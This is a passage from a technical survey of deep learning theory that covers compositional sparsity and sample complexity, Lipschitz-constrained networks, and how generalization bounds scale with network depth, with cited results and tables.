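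There is no reason to expect 100 examples to be enough to learn such a tree. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to keep the constants small, and the proof's limit on the number of weights for a single two-variable part is more than 144,000 times N. As before, the rates are more reliable than the totals. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data for the tree and 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) times as much for the arbitrary function.

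The constants can make the result useless, as Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) observed in their *Discussion* of Schmidt-Hieber's paper. Their example is a sum of d one-variable functions, which should be an easy case. If a single part performs the whole addition, that part depends on d variables, and the proof then requires a sample larger than d^d, which is about 10^115 for 64 inputs. They suggest splitting the addition into a tree of pairwise sums. Schmidt-Hieber's *Rejoinder* (2020) instead builds a separate network for each summand, which reduces the dependence on dimension to a factor of d. The pairwise tree of Lipschitz functions doesn't have this problem, because the same condition requires only 16 examples.

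Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also requires that most weights be zero, but Ghorbani and colleagues found no such sparsity in VGG-19, a large image classifier. Later results drop this requirement. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) obtains the rate n^(−2s/(2s+t)), up to a factor of log⁴ n, for ordinary fully connected ReLU networks whose depth grows like log n.

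A fully connected layer of width H has about H² weights, so a layer wide enough for N separate cells would have about N² weights, and the estimation error would be far too large. Tang avoids this by splitting the variables of each part into two halves, computing about √N functions of each half, and multiplying them together to cover all N cells. A width of about √N is then enough, which is of order n^(1/4) for the pairwise tree. The theorem on compositions states a larger width, which would worsen the rate, but the lemma behind it gives the smaller one. The constant in the bound depends on the number of nodes in the target's diagram, which include the d inputs, although Tang says the constant doesn't depend on d.

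### What other methods achieve

Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which write a function as a sum of small localised waves and estimate the coefficient of each. In d dimensions, each wave is a product of d one-dimensional waves. Both methods estimate a function of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable with smoothness s of at most 1. Networks reach an error rate of n^(−2s/(2s+1)), but wavelet estimators can't do better than n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With d = 64 and s = 1, these rates are n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/33).

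Wavelets fail here because the target varies along a diagonal, which wavelets aligned with the axes match badly. At resolution 2^(−j), some choice of h produces about 2^(jd) coefficients, each with a square of about 2^(−j(2s+d)). Noise gives each estimated coefficient a variance of at least 1/n. Including a wavelet adds that variance to the error, and leaving it out adds the square of its coefficient. At the resolution where the squared coefficient equals 1/n, the total error is 2^(jd)/n, or n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

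This comparison supports learned features more than depth. The target depends on a single direction, so a shallow network can approximate it with few units, and Bauer and Kohler cite classical estimators that reach the one-variable rate for such functions. In 2007, Horowitz and Mammen got the one-variable rate for nested sums of one-variable functions using smoothing splines instead of a network, but their method assumes that particular kind of nesting. The networks that Bauer and Kohler analyse require the number of levels and the number of variables per part to be known or chosen on held-out data. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires less, namely enough layers and roughly the right number of nonzero weights.

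Bauer and Kohler tested their networks on simulated data. The table gives median squared errors on new inputs after training on 200 examples with 5% noise. Each error is divided by the error from always predicting the average. The matched network has sparse connections laid out like the model, and its settings were chosen on held-out data. The other networks are fully connected.

| Target | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 7 | Matched network | Nearest neighbours |
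|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition A, 7 inputs | 0.106 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.038 | 0.540 |
| Composition B, 7 inputs | 0.364 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.830 |
| Composition C, 10 inputs | 0.239 | 0.428 | 0.547 | 0.034 | 0.794 |
| Sum of one-variable functions, 7 inputs | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.203 |

On composition C, the matched network had about a seventh of the error of the next best method, the shallow network. Adding layers to the fully connected networks made them worse on that target. On composition B, the extra layers helped a great deal, and the depth-4 network did as well as the matched one. The deeper networks were also narrower, with at most 15 units per layer at depth 4 and 10 at depth 7, compared with 75 at depth 2, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It does suggest that knowing the structure helps more than having enough layers to represent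 it.

### From approximation to sample size

The last step of these proofs doesn't depend on trees. If networks with P nonzero weights of reasonable size can approximate the target to within a squared error of ε, their estimation error is again about P/n, up to the same factors, so about P/ε examples reduce it to ε. If P grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, so does the number of examples needed. Networks that can approximate a target without the curse can therefore also reach low test error without it, as long as training finds the network with the lowest training error.

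*Analysis of the Generalization Error* (2018) does this for the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the fair price of an option on d assets. An option's payoff depends on future asset prices, and ignoring interest, its value at today's prices x is the expected payoff. The learner repeatedly draws x at random, simulates one set of future prices from it, and records the payoff. Regressing the payoffs on x recovers the pricing function.

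In the model, each simulated set of future prices is a linear function of x plus a constant. A network can therefore average the payoff over many simulations by running copies of a payoff network side by side, each with its own first layer. The sampling argument that gave dimension-free rates for the F1 norm also shows that the number of copies needed for squared error ε is of order 1/ε times a power of d. If small networks can represent the payoff, a network of polynomial size can represent the price, and a polynomial number of simulated examples is enough to learn it.

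This result applies to deep networks, but a shallow network is sometimes enough. For example, one common option pays the amount by which a weighted sum of prices falls short of an agreed level. A single ReLU unit can compute that payoff, so the averaged network is shallow.

### Is every computable function a composition?

All of this assumes that real targets are compositions of functions of few variables. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), Poggio and his co-authors at first only conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure on the problems people pose. In 2024, Poggio and Fraser made the much stronger claim that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning that it is a composition of polynomially many functions, each of which depends on at most a fixed small number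 of variables.

Danhofer and colleagues proved in July 2025 that every efficiently computable function can be built from functions of few variables. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can evaluate it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Any such computation translates into a Boolean circuit with polynomially many gates. Each gate reads a small fixed number of bits, so the gates are the functions of few variables that make up the original function.

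The claim seems important because it needs no special assumption about images or language. Whatever produces the right answers in a learning problem, such as a person recognising a face or a physical process, presumably takes a reasonable number of steps. If so, the claim implies that the target is compositionally sparse.

The claim also implies that the number of training examples needed avoids the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a circuit has S inputs and gates in total, and each gate reads two bits. There are 16 possible gates and at most S² pairs of bits for each one to read, so there are at most (16S²)^S circuits. For S = 10,000, the finite-class bound implies that the gap between training and test error is below 0.1 once there are about 10.6 million examples. A search through all the circuits would find one with no training error, so its test error would be below 0.1.

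But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the parts are smooth. A circuit that works on real numbers must first read off their binary digits, and the tenth binary digit of x flips 1,023 times as x goes from 0 to 1. Each flip is a jump, so no Lipschitz condition holds there. Danhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by defining efficient computability for digital functions, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The gate AND is ReLU(x + y − 1), and "exactly one of x and y" is ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). The claim about representation therefore holds for digital data, but the rates of Bauer and Kohler and of Schmidt-Hieber don't follow from it, because they assume smooth parts and a fixed number of levels.

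The theorem also does not guarantee that the number of levels is small. Polynomially many gates can form a single chain with as many levels as the computation has steps. If each of 1,000 successive parts multiplies errors by up to 1.1, the chain can multiply them by up to about 10^41. Bauer and Kohler acknowledge that the number of weights in their networks grows exponentially with the number of levels, but argue that typical technical systems have only a few levels. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models can handle long chains by writing out intermediate steps before giving a result, so that each run of the network has to compute only a short piece of the chain.

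*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation* gives a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of many others, which doesn't reduce to a few functions of a few inputs each. But the formal definition only requires the number of functions to be polynomial. A simulation of 100 masses adds up 4,950 pairwise forces per time step, or about 5 million over 1,000 steps, and each force depends on just two masses. The path is therefore compositionally sparse, but the composition is long, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially along it.

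Learnability is the most serious problem. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples, however it represents them. A good cipher is fast to compute, so it is compositionally sparse, but learning to predict its output from examples would mean breaking it. The 10.6 million examples may contain enough information to identify a circuit, but under this assumption no fast method can find that circuit in every case.

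Danhofer and colleagues accept this but reply that it concerns the worst case. Many narrower classes are learnable. For example, about m²d examples are enough to learn a polynomial in d bits with only m terms. They also argue that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the learner gets training data for each part separately, and that ordinary text supplies much of this data because people write down their intermediate steps. In support, they cite an analysis of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first formed an internal representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in parts, but it doesn't show that the network would have learned to do so from questions and final answers alone.

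These replies are reasonable, but they shift the explanation away from compositional sparsity. Ciphers and photographs both satisfy its definition, so it can't explain why networks learn to classify photographs but fail to predict ciphers. The explanation has to be a narrower property, such as few levels, smooth parts or visible intermediate results, and researchers need evidence that the functions in their field have it. Tang, an economist, thinks compositional structure is often hard to justify in empirical economics and low-dimensional data are easier to check for. Even where the right structure is present, the sample-size theorems assume that training finds a network with nearly the lowest possible training error, which gradient training may not do.

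## What bounding the Lipschitz constant does and does not achieve

Another way to make learning easier is to restrict the network instead of the target, by limiting its Lipschitz constant. A small change in the input then never causes a large change in the output, so the network is stable against measurement noise and inputs altered to fool it. The limit also keeps the network from following the noise in every example. But it doesn't help with the curse of dimensionality on its own, because far too many functions satisfy it.

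The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, but the product is easy to compute, so most methods limit the product instead.

### Too many functions remain

*Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) uses Lipschitz functions as classifiers. Suppose the output is at least 1 on every example of one class and at most −1 on every example of the other. If the Lipschitz constant is L, examples of different classes must be at least 2/L apart, so 1/L acts as a margin.

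In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) took from that work an estimate of how many examples guarantee a small gap between training and test error. The number grows like (L/γ)^d, where γ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the others. With ten layers of spectral norm 2, L can reach 2^10, which gives the estimate a factor of 2^(10d). Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that limiting the Lipschitz constant isn't enough to control the gap.

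Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, stated the same point as a bound on Rademacher complexity. If the norm product is at most L, the inputs have length at most r and the loss has Lipschitz constant G, the complexity is at most a constant times

G·r·L·n^(−1/d).

The proof covers all Lipschitz functions at once and does not use the network's layered structure, so for a given product of layer norms the bound is the same for 3 layers as for 300. But halving the bound takes 2^d times as many examples, where d is the input dimension. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, d is 3072.

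This is only an upper bound, but networks whose true Lipschitz constant is limited do not form a much smaller class than the Lipschitz functions. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (2024) proves that ReLU networks can approximate Lipschitz functions ever more closely while their own Lipschitz constant stays at the optimal value. Large enough networks can therefore closely approximate all the pyramid functions that cause the curse. Limiting a product of larger matrix norms can remove d from the exponent, as Golowich and colleagues also showed, but only because small norms exclude most Lipschitz functions.

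### Layers that cannot stretch distances

The simplest way to enforce a limit is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. No layer can then stretch a vector, but layers can still shrink one. If each of ten layers in a row preserves lengths along one direction and halves them along another, lengths along the second direction shrink by a factor of about 1,000.

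Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve all lengths. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. Björck's method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), where I is the identity matrix. If W is the single number 0.8, the first two steps give 0.944 and 0.995, approaching 1. The Cayley transform takes a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + B/2)(I − B/2)^(−1). The result is orthogonal for every such B, so training can adjust B freely within that constraint. For 2 by 2 matrices, the transform produces every rotation except the half turn. In general, it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that reverse some direction.

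A ReLU network can't represent |x| if every layer has spectral norm at most 1, even though |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers for this limitation, one by Huster, Chiang and Chadha and the other by Anil, Lucas and Grosse.

The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. No layer can enlarge a change in x, so for the output to have this slope, no layer can shrink the change either. A ReLU unit that is off does not pass on its share of the change. Every unit in the first hidden layer that responds to x must therefore stay on for x both below and above zero. A unit that is always on is linear, so the first hidden layer is linear in x. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the entire network can only compute a straight line, not |x|.

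Anil and colleagues got around this by replacing ReLU with sorting. Their MaxMin activation takes hidden units in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller, while FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges the numbers in a vector, so it preserves the vector's length. To compute |x|, the first layer sends x to the pair x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the second layer divides their difference by √2 to give |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

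Another solution keeps ReLU but subtracts its output from the input. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, include such a design, Convex Potential Layers, in their comparisons. Each layer maps h to

h − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, and has Lipschitz constant at most 1 whatever W is. With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes h − 2·ReLU(h), which equals −|h|.

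### The norm product and the true constant

An ordinary ReLU network can represent |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) if we allow it a norm product of 2. That seems a small price, but it multiplies from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with the tent function

Z(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the norm product is 2. Now feed the tent into itself. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1/2, where Z leaves its input unchanged, so m composed copies compute exactly the same function as one copy. The Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the norm product is 2^m, which exceeds a million for 20 copies.

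The product is too large because it allows both hidden units to be on at once, when in fact one is on only when the other is off. Shi and her co-authors correct this with a split spectral norm product. For each layer, they consider the submatrices that keep at most one unit from every exactly opposite pair, among both inputs and outputs. They take the largest spectral norm among these submatrices and multiply these norms across layers. For the tent, each submatrix is a single 1 or −1, so the split product is 1 for any number of copies.

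This removes only one cause of looseness. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its norm product and split product are both a million. Rescaling is another cause. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can greatly increase the norm product. Kuang and colleagues cite published measurements in which the norm product exceeded better estimates of the Lipschitz constant by factors from about 100 to more than 10^20.

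Some of this excess is easy to remove. For a small ReLU network trained on MNIST, the norm product was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of the units reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, certified an upper bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the norm product is a better guide to the Lipschitz constant when training penalises it. Many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, and the penalty pushes training towards those with small norms. They prove this for a linear network that has to compute the identity. The smallest possible norm product is then 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant, and the network reaches it exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. For nonlinear networks the argument is a heuristic, so they also changed the activation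 so that each unit outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes add up to 1, so a unit's output always responds to changes in its input.

They call the penalised product an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some functions over others, but their classification results are mainly about training loss. On MNIST they tried ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, and their network had the lowest training loss at seven of them. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so a tenfold change in the limit made almost no difference on this easy task.

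Their second experiment gives some evidence about test error. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, measured in a learned distance, compressed each digit to between 8 and 128 numbers and reconstructed it. The cosine–sine network had the lowest error on both training and test images at every compressed size. On training images, its error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks did about as well as the linear method or worse. The comparison included no unconstrained network, so the experiment supports this way of enforcing a limit more than it supports the limit itself.

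### Smooth targets under a fixed limit

The usual proofs that deep networks reach the minimax rate don't show whether stability reduces accuracy, because the norm products of their networks grow without limit as the error shrinks. These networks use a separate Taylor polynomial in each cell of a grid, here with K cells per side. Selecting a cell sharply requires steep functions, and multiplying accurately requires many composed layers.

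Shi and colleagues rebuilt these steps with the split product held fixed. To multiply, a network needs squares, and the standard approximation on the unit interval is

x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₘ(x)/4^m,

where Tᵢ is a sawtooth that moves between 0 and 1 with slope 2^i. The error is at most 4^(−(m+1)). But the network makes Tₘ by feeding T₁ into itself m times, and multiplying the norms of those copies gives (6√2)^m, or about 8.5^m.

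They solve this by dividing each Tᵢ by 2^i, so that its slope is 1. Between steps, the network can magnify a signal and later shrink it by the same factor, since the two norms multiply to 1. With D hidden layers of width 3, the new network approximates x² to within 2^(−D), and its split product never exceeds √(2e), about 2.33. This is close to 2, the true Lipschitz constant of x² on this interval.

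Joining the local pieces is harder, because a function that switches on within one cell has a slope of about K. Shi and colleagues begin with a coarse interpolation of the target and add corrections on finer and finer grids. A one-dimensional example illustrates why the slopes of these corrections stay small. Suppose the target's second derivative is at most 1. Straight-line interpolation between points a distance h apart then misses the value at the midpoint by at most h²/8. The correction is a tent of that height and half-width h/2, so its slope is at most h/4. If h starts at 1 and halves each time, the slopes are at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to no more than 1/2 however fine the grid becomes. The higher-order Taylor terms carry powers of 1/K, which help to offset the switching functions' slope of about K.

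The resulting theorem covers targets with s derivatives, where s is greater than d/2 + 1. A network whose depth is of order D·log D approximates such a target everywhere to within an error of order

D^(−s/d),

while its width and split product stay below fixed limits. With four inputs and four derivatives, the error falls like 1/D. Extra layers thus reduce the approximation error without making the network more sensitive.

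Under a fixed norm limit, the proven rates for very smooth targets are faster for deep networks than for shallow ones. Yang and Zhou showed that a shallow network of width W reaches an error of order W^(−(d+3)/(2d)) with a fixed norm once the target's smoothness s exceeds (d+3)/2, but this exponent doesn't improve for smoother targets. With four inputs and eight derivatives, the error exponent is 7/8 in the shallow network's width W and 2 in the deep network's depth parameter D, and the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to W or D. However, the two results limit different norms, and neither exponent is a proven limit on what the other kind of network can do.

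To learn from examples, Shi and colleagues minimise

Train(f) + λ · (split norm product of f).

The sample-size calculation is again a balance of two errors. At fixed width and fixed split product, the metric entropy of the networks grows in proportion to depth, apart from logarithms, so the estimation error is about D/n. The squared approximation error is D^(−2s/d). The two are equal when D = n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives an expected excess test error of order

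n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

up to a factor smaller than log² n. This is Stone's minimax rate. The penalty weight λ goes to zero at about the same speed, but the expected split product of the fitted network stays below a constant as the sample and the depth grow.

With the Lipschitz constant bounded, an adversary who moves each test input by up to η can increase the expected squared error by at most a constant times η², and this constant doesn't grow with depth. A similar bound holds when the inputs are themselves estimates, such as features computed by another network.

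The constants in the proof are useless in practice. For one group of Taylor terms, the stated limit on the split product is about 138 with one input but has more than a trillion digits with two. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the penalised error, and the right depth and penalty depend on the unknown smoothness s.

Results from simulations with one and two inputs were far better than those constants suggest. Shi and colleagues trained networks of width 8 and depth 3 to 11, using held-out data to choose the depth and the penalty, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows averages for 500 observations at the highest noise level. Sensitivity is the largest change in output per unit change in input that they found on a fine grid.

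| Target | Inputs | Test error × 1,000, no penalty | Test error × 1,000, penalty | Sensitivity, no penalty | Sensitivity, penalty | Sensitivity of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 1 | 11.00 | 11.25 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Composition | 2 | 41.21 | 34.35 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Product of cosines | 1 | 5.73 | 5.79 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Product of cosines | 2 | 53.96 | 46.12 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
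| Sum of sines | 1 | 5.50 | 4.53 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Sum of sines | 2 | 12.43 | 9.14 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The penalty reduced sensitivity by 31% to 75% across all 24 settings, which covered four noise levels. With one input, the penalised networks had slightly higher test error in 10 of 12 settings, but with two inputs they had lower test error in all 12, by 1% to 26%. Limiting sensitivity can therefore lower test error in small noisy samples, even though it doesn't improve the rate. Two inputs are too few to show whether the benefit grows with dimension, and Shi and colleagues leave high-dimensional problems to future work.

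### Where the dimension remains

The rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) still depends on the dimension d. Requiring stability worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor, but it can't improve on a minimax rate, which applies to every method.

The theorem requires the target's smoothness s to be greater than d/2 + 1, where d is the number of inputs. The exponent 2s/(2s+d) is then always above 1/2, so halving the error never takes more than about four times the data. But the target must have another derivative for every two inputs added, almost exactly as in Bach's condition for a finite F1 norm. If the target is only Lipschitz, the theorem doesn't apply, and the minimax rate is as slow as before.

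If the inputs lie near a set of dimension q, the gap bound for all Lipschitz functions improves from n^(−1/d) to about n^(−1/q). *Constrained Neural Networks and Their Applications to Nonparametric Regression and Adversarial Learning* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that regression using ReLU networks with limits on both their size and their Lipschitz constant avoids the curse under a new low-dimensional condition on the data. It also reports that this regression reaches the minimax rate both when the inputs lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold and when they fill the whole cube, although the rate for the cube depends on d again.

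The target's structure matters just as much under a stricter limit. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) use a norm product based on Frobenius norms (the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They prove that, for arbitrary Lipschitz functions of ten variables, a network of depth 11 with norm product K reaches an error of order K^(−1/56). Under that guarantee, halving the error requires a norm product 2^56 (about 7 × 10^16) times as large. For compositional targets, the exponent depends on how many variables each part takes and on the number of levels.

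## What each added layer costs in the bounds

Extra layers can bring a network closer to its target, but they also enlarge the set of functions that training can produce, which can widen the gap between training and test error. Theorists disagree widely about the size of this effect. In some bounds each extra layer doubles the possible gap, while in others it leaves the possible gap unchanged. The difference depends mostly on how a small change in one layer spreads through later layers.

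### Swapping one layer at a time

Compare the network f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) with another whose layers are g₁, g₂ and g₃. Suppose each gⱼ stays within δ of fⱼ at every input, and no fⱼ stretches distances by more than a factor Λ. We can turn the first network into the second by swapping one layer at a time:

f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) → f₃(f₂(g₁(x))) → f₃(g₂(g₁(x))) → g₃(g₂(g₁(x))).

Each swap changes the output of its own layer by at most δ, and every later layer can multiply that change by Λ, as with the errors in a tree of functions. For k layers, the two networks therefore differ by at most

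δ · (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(k−1)).

This is a telescoping argument, because the intermediate networks cancel when we add the differences. With 16 layers, the total is below 2δ if Λ = 1/2, 16δ if Λ = 1, and 65,535δ if Λ = 2.

The same argument counts networks. If N balls of radius δ cover all the possible single layers, then choosing one ball centre for each layer gives N^k networks. Every k-layer network lies within the total above of one of them. A layer with p parameters has a metric entropy of about p·ln(1/δ), so the k-layer networks have an entropy of at most about

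k · p · [ ln(1/ε) + ln(1 + Λ + … + Λ^(k−1)) ]

at radius ε. With 16 layers and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 7.4 for Λ = 1 and 15.7 for Λ = 2. Stretching by a factor of 65,535 only about doubles the entropy, because the stretch enters through its logarithm.

Counting parameters in a different way leads to a similar result. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian showed in 2019 that, for ReLU networks with W weights and depth D, it is at most of order WD·log W. A network of width h has about Dh² weights, so the bound on the gap is of order

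Dh/√n,

apart from logarithms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, quote it in this form. Going from 4 layers to 16 makes this bound four times as large, which is a modest price. The width is a bigger problem. At depth 5 and width 1,024, the formula falls below 1 only after about 26 million examples.

### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

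Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the norm-based bound for linear functions to deep networks. Let M be the product of the largest Frobenius norms allowed in the D layers, and let r be the largest length of an input. Their proof peels off one layer at a time. Each step multiplies the Rademacher complexity by that layer's norm and also by 2, because a ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently and the proof has to handle each sign separately. The result is a bound of order

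2^D · M · r/√n.

The required sample grows with the square of this bound, so each layer multiplies it by 4 even if all the norms are 1.

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, not the networks. Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with networks that have a single unit in every hidden layer. If the later weights are positive, ReLU(w₃·ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁·x))) is just w₂w₃·ReLU(w₁·x). Such a chain, of any depth, is no harder to learn than a single ReLU unit whose norm equals the product of the chain's norms.

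Their remedy is to put the random sum inside an exponential before peeling. If S is the sum of the network's outputs with random signs attached, then for any positive λ

E[max S] ≤ (1/λ) · ln E[max exp(λS)].

Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns 2^D into D·ln 2. The best choice of λ balances a term of D·ln 2/λ against one that grows with λ, which gives

Rademacher complexity ≤ M · r · (√(2·ln 2·D) + 1)/√n.

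The explicit depth factor is now 3.4 for 4 layers and 5.7 for 16, in place of 16 and 65,536.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used covering numbers and spectral norms instead. The telescoping argument explains the form of their result. Give layer j a share εⱼ of the total error ε. Covering that layer then takes an entropy of about (aⱼ/εⱼ)², where aⱼ is r times the product of all the spectral norms, times a ratio ρⱼ. This ratio is the sum of the lengths of the rows of layer j's weight matrix, divided by the matrix's spectral norm. Dividing up ε in the cheapest way gives a total entropy of (a₁^(2/3) + … + a_D^(2/3))³/ε², and hence a bound of order

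(product of spectral norms) · (ρ₁^(2/3) + … + ρ_D^(2/3))^(3/2) · r/√n,

apart from logarithms. Every ρⱼ is at least 1, so the bound grows at least like D^(3/2). Even with a norm product of 1, it exceeds 1 at about 39 layers if there are 60,000 training examples.

The table compares the bounds these formulas give with a million examples, for a network with ten inputs and ten units in every hidden layer. The inputs form a vector of length at most 1, the hidden weight matrices are orthogonal, and the output weights form a vector of length 1. The table sets unspecified constants to one and drops logarithms.

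| Bound | Depth 4 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, Dh/√n | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Spectral norms | 0.058 | 0.59 |
| Frobenius norms with √D | 0.11 | 180,000 |
| Frobenius norms with 2^D | 0.51 | 2 billion |

Replacing 2^D with √D greatly reduces the Frobenius bound, but the bound is still too large to be useful. An orthogonal 10 by 10 matrix doesn't stretch any vector, yet its Frobenius norm is √10, so the product of the norms rises from 32 at depth 4 to 32 million at depth 16. If every Frobenius norm were 1, the √D bound would be only 0.0034 at depth 4 and 0.0057 at depth 16. But a matrix with Frobenius norm 1 can preserve lengths along at most one direction, so these layers would pass on very little information.

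Golowich and colleagues also found a bound that doesn't contain the depth D. The ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the matrix transmits a single direction. If the product of these ratios across all layers is at most R, some layer has a ratio of at most R^(1/D), which is close to 1 in a very deep network. That layer passes on little more than one number, so the network is close to a shallower network followed by a function of one variable, which is easy to learn.

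This version falls only as n^(−1/4), so with a million examples and R = e, it beats the √D version only beyond roughly 1,000 layers. It also still contains the product of the Frobenius norms, and Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that holding this product constant is restrictive. If each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 2^D again.

A better proof can't remove the norm product in general, because Golowich and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of networks with bounded Frobenius norms can be at least of order M·r/√n. Here M is the product of the layers' norm bounds, r is the bound on the input norm, and n is the number of training examples. If only the spectral norms are bounded, this lower bound gains a factor of √h, where h is the network's width. Controlling the product of the spectral norms, which is the usual upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, therefore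 can't make the complexity bound independent of the network's size.

### Bounds that rise with more data

Doubling every weight matrix of a depth-5 ReLU classifier without offsets multiplies its scores and its norm product by 32 but changes none of its predictions. A useful bound must therefore divide the norm product by γ, the margin between the correct class's score and the others (*Explaining generalization in deep learning*, 2021). The bound limits the difference between the test error and the share of training examples with a margin below γ.

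Nagarajan and Kolter measured such bounds on networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 that they trained on MNIST. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With n training examples, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, which outweighed the 1/√n in the formulas. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound and a related one both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 but made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. A bound based on the parameter count, by contrast, shrinks with more data. The norm-based bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples.

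Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that changing the norm would not fix the underlying problem. Most generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Excluding functions that training never selects can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter took this as far as possible, keeping only functions that gradient descent produces and whose test error is at most ε. In three constructed examples, the best two-sided uniform bound was still at least about 1 − ε.

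The simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a useful part and a great many coordinates of pure noise. Training adds up the examples, so the weights retain some of every training example's noise. The noise in a new example barely correlates with this retained noise, so the useful part determines the answer and the test error is tiny. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a sample that is just as likely as the original. On that sample, the retained noise pushes every answer the wrong way, and the classifier's error is nearly 1. Any bound that covers all the classifiers that training might produce has to allow for this gap between the error on a sample and the test error.

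This is strong evidence against explaining every success of deep learning through uniform convergence, but it doesn't rule the method out for networks in general. The proofs concern particular data distributions and training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say uniform convergence might still work with a penalty such as weight decay.

*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) bounds the error of multilayer networks regularised with a penalty on the path norm, which adds up products of weights along the routes from inputs to output. The bound reproduces double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as networks grow. The theorem does not cover networks trained without that penalty.

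*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) bounds test error without norms, using the chance P that a network with random weights gives the right label for every training example. The finite-class bound divides the risk of failure equally among N functions. If we instead divide it according to how often random weights produce each function, ln(1/P) replaces ln N. For a network with no errors on n training examples, the limit on test error is ln(1/P)/n plus smaller terms. With 10,000 examples and P = e^(−1000), this is about 0.1.

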